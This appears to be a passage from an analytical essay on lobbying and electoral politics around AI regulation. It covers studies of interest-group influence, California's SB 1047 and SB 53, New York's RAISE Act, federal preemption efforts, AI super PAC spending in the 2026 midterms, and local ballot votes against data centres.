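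Safety groups and their funders also use several of these channels. Coefficient Giving, for example, paid for fellowships that placed people with AI policy training in congressional offices and federal agencies. A few well-placed staff members may give a small movement more access than dozens of hired lobbyists would. Critics who call this capture have a point about the method, but the donors were not trying to weaken regulation of their own products.

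### Whether the better-resourced side wins

Business's larger numbers matter only if they change what governments do. The best-known test of whether they do is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and recorded whether the federal government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle- and high-income people and identified which of the country's most powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

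In Gilens and Page's analysis, the preferences of the rich and of organised groups predicted policy well, while those of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. When they divided up the groups, they estimated an effect of 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups such as unions and the main association of retired people. The gap arose mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. Individual groups of the two kinds were about equally influential.

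For the AI debate, this finding suggests that the ratio of business lobbies to others may matter more than any special power of a single company. But the mass-based groups in the study had large memberships and appeared on lists of Washington's strongest lobbies, so a safety group with thirty employees and no members may have much less effect.

Critics have focused on the claim about ordinary citizens. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that middle-income and rich people agree so often that the statistical model would tend to underestimate middle-income people's influence even if they had plenty of it. The model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. These criticisms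 weaken the comparison between business and mass-based groups less. But that comparison is still a correlation, and a group that lobbies on issues where it is likely to win will look more influential than it is.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues chose 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, rather than issues from opinion polls. They interviewed people on the various sides and followed each issue for up to four years. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

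One explanation is that rich companies often had poorer citizen groups as allies and other rich companies as opponents, so the two sides could be fairly well matched. Another is that existing policy already reflected earlier contests. An industry that won favourable rules twenty years ago needs only to prevent changes today, so the effect of its money is that policy stays the same. Baumgartner's result is thus compatible with a strong bias towards business, though it suggests that money is unlikely to buy a new law.

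Defending the status quo is easier than changing it because a bill can fail at many points and legislators have time for only a few subjects. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. A developer that opposes most of those bills would probably see them fail even if it spent nothing on lobbying. The same inertia helps safety groups when companies need Congress to act, as they do to override state AI laws.

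### When lobbying cancels out

In *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), David Austen-Smith and John Wright offered another explanation for weak correlations between money and results. They asked why groups often lobby legislators who already agree with them, and argued that groups do this to prevent the other side from changing those legislators' minds.

Suppose a senator intends to vote for mandatory testing of AI models, so a safety group has no reason to lobby her. Then a developer's lobbyists tell her that the tests would delay a medical product by a year. The safety group sends an engineer to dispute the estimate, and she votes as she had intended. A researcher would see two lobbying campaigns and no change in her vote. But if the safety group had been unable to send anyone, the developer might have won her vote.

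Austen-Smith and Wright tested the idea using the Senate's 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, and found that groups lobbied friendly senators largely in response to lobbying by their opponents. Baumgartner and Beth Leech disputed this reading in 1996, partly because groups have many other reasons to lobby their allies. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that a group may simply be helping an ally do more, by drafting her amendments or preparing her for a hearing.

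If the theory is even partly right, safety lobbying may be valuable even when it seems to achieve nothing. A small group can offset a much larger one on a single bill, because a second engineer who repeats the first one's answer adds little. But a small group can't cover fifty bills at once, so the danger in a ratio like 4.6 to one is that nobody answers the companies on some of them.

### Access in Brussels

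Industry has had an even larger lead in access in the European Union, at least by one measure. In *Byte by Byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84, civil-society groups 12 and academics one. The EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024, with binding duties for developers of the most capable models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, as many companies had asked it to do. Their lobbying may have caused that, but European governments also feared falling behind in AI investment, and Lindblom would have expected that fear to have much the same effect.

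## Elections, state laws and public opposition to AI

Most voters never learn what lobbyists tell members of Congress, and Schattschneider thought this suited whichever side was already winning. His second argument in *The Semisovereign People* was that the number of people drawn into a dispute, which he called the scope of conflict, often decides the result. He compared politics to a fight watched by a crowd so much larger than the two fighters that whichever one it joins will probably win. The losing fighter therefore has reason to call for help, while the other would prefer the crowd to stay out.

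If a company persuades a committee chair to drop a testing requirement from an AI bill, a safety group that wanted the requirement can still press for a recorded floor vote, take the proposal to a state legislature or make it an issue in the next election. At each step, more of the decision-makers have never met the company's lobbyists, and more must answer to voters. Popularity therefore matters more relative to technical knowledge, which hurts an unpopular industry.

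Schattschneider expected newcomers to a conflict to bring their own grievances and change what it was about, so a group that draws in the public may end up on the winning side of a fight over a different issue.

### Safety laws in California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress.

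The opposition led legislators to amend the bill before the final votes, removing a proposed state agency for advanced AI and limiting the attorney general's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for both changes. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the amended bill tentative support. Hollywood actors and their union urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it covered only the most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

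The legislature's votes had widened the conflict, but the veto stage narrowed it again because the bill's opponents now needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. It is hard to know whether they did, since he had his own reasons to worry about California's technology industry. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote much of that advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

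In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied for a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's SB 53, and the sponsors won back some of their provisions in negotiations before she signed the bill in December.

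| Text | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Deadline for reporting a safety incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

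Safety groups failed to keep the ban on risky releases in either state, but they won requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents. No American law had required these developers to do either before. The companies avoided the costliest duties and got nearly the same rules in two large states. In each state, the governor had more influence over the final text than any single lobby.

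### Attempts to override the states

Companies that disliked these laws could also ask Congress to override them. Congress represents far more people than a state legislature, but a national conflict can still involve few people if hardly anyone notices it. In May 2025 the House passed a long budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Some members who voted for the bill later said they hadn't known the ban was in it.

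The opponents who then joined in had little to do with AI safety groups. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Child-safety groups feared the ban would block laws on chatbots and online abuse. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from that state, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for such laws. She abandoned it when critics called the exceptions too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

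Senators were less opposed to preemption than that vote suggests. After Blackburn's compromise collapsed, supporters of the ban expected to lose and had little reason to go on record for it. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it. Safety groups had also campaigned against the ban, but a Republican senator could side with the governors and parents who opposed it without accepting any of the safety groups' beliefs about AI catastrophe.

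House leaders tried again to pass preemption that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the new statutes stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted. The order also directed officials to propose a national law that would leave state child-safety rules alone, which suggests how much those groups' opposition had mattered.

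The White House also pressed individual legislators. It tried to make Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Fiefia made AI companies' money an issue in his race for the state Senate, which he won.

In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer more in return for it. A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little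 about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September went further. It would have overridden state AI laws, but also imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 included no federal safety rules to replace them. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a power that neither California nor New York had been able to enact. State laws probably helped cause this shift, because they gave companies a reason to want a federal bill and gave the companies' opponents something to trade.

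No such trade has become law. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted in late October that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law and that the dispute over Colorado's AI law had reached the courts. Any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will lapse in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will then be able to demand more in exchange for preemption, though President Trump can veto what they pass.

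### What the super PACs spent

The two main super PAC networks fought largely over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Leading the Future wants a single national law that does so, while Public First, whose affiliated nonprofit has received money from Anthropic, opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, both networks support some guardrails, including protection for children online, and disagree most about preemption.

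AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is a large sum for one industry's dispute, but only about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races (Semblen, 2026, *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*).

Safety-aligned groups outspent industry groups. Rogelberg cites a June count that put safety-aligned spending at nearly $28 million and industry spending at $22 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November the same tracker showed $44.4 million against $27.9 million. The $44.4 million also includes populist super PACs, which campaign against AI companies over jobs and data centres as well as safety. The two November totals sum to less than $79 million, probably because the trackers count different groups.

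Both trackers follow direct spending on federal candidates. They leave out state races, where super PACs on both sides were also active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), and nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The industry also chose not to spend all it had. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, more than enough to close the gap.

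Some of the industry's advertising did not draw voters into the conflict over AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 campaign by American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, for the congressional candidate Chris Gober. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. It could appeal to voters who had no view on AI companies, so the companies could gain an ally without persuading the public to support their position on AI.

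Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted them to expect help. If he is right, the spending could affect legislators who never faced an advertisement, and counting wins and losses would miss that effect.

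### The race in New York's 12th District

Both networks had a chance to send that message when Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg puts the total from all the safety-aligned super PACs at $19 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

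Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The industry had kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him also supported it. The safety groups had spent more than 40 per cent of their side's national total on the losing candidate.

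Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". By Schattschneider's reasoning, it was a mistake to start a public fight when a quiet one would have worked. But both men had reason to describe the attacks this way, and $15 million of advertising in Bores's favour would also have raised his profile.

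Observers expected Lasher to win, and he also had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. His victory is therefore poor evidence that Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat. Calvin pointed out that the group did not claim credit for the defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

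### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future had been more willing to claim credit in the spring, when Fox News reported its "string of primary wins" and its plan to spend $1.5 million on three more Republicans, all running in reliably Republican districts. Primaries in such districts can be competitive, but general elections usually aren't, so a super PAC that counts wins in both overstates its success.

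Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups, shows how much a super PAC's overall win rate can differ from its record in competitive races. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

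The AI groups mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and campaign-finance observers told him that the companies had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In the largest exception, two Leading the Future affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

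Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including some of Public First's own. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and that he then lost in a district redrawn to favour his party. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

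A national swing to the Democrats explains many of these results better than anything the AI groups did. Democrats won both chambers and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In such a year, almost any group that mainly attacked Republicans would have a good record. All 11 targets of two populist super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. But AI-sceptic groups as a whole had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

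Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI. In an exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people chose other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. An earlier survey by Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had grown faster than that of any other issue. People may agree that AI matters when a pollster names it and still vote on something else. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but that the new Congress makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

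Even when a super PAC's spending decides an election, the winner still has to get a bill through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president. The winner may also disagree with the donors about what the bill should contain.

### The votes against data centres

Voters gave a much clearer answer on data centres. They went against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures in ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Ohio towns that banned all new data centres and others that banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

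Such questions tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the figure of 40 out of 41 does not measure national opinion. But opposition is also common elsewhere. Rouhandeh reports that seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their own communities, and 71 per cent of respondents in an Ohio poll favoured a temporary ban on building them.

Much of this looks like one of Truman's potential groups organising after a disturbance. Construction crews arrived, electricity bills rose, and people who had never lobbied anyone began going to meetings. Politicians responded, as Truman would have predicted. In Texas, James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which researchers expect to cost nearly $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an El Paso organiser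 said that rural voters had connected the exemption with the closing of their schools.

Mahoney (2026) points out in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had already been fighting data centres for years. They had not won this widely before, which suggests that growth in the number of people affected mattered as much as the decision to organise.

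Olson's theory helps explain why opposition to data centres spread more easily than a mass movement for AI safety. Few people live near any one site, they often know each other, and each may lose sleep or money if the project goes ahead. Once someone has collected the signatures for a ballot measure, the others only have to vote. The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is spread over everyone, and a town cannot secure it through a local vote.

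Opponents of data centres and AI safety advocates share only some aims. Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were mainly concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of building. A company could address the concern about costs by paying for its own power supply. Residents might then accept a data centre that trains an untested model, and if they still refused, the company could try to build in another county.

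Safety groups that want to halt the most advanced AI development have more to gain from these votes than groups that want testing and disclosure. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Delays on that scale might slow the training of larger models, or push construction to countries where American safety groups have no influence.
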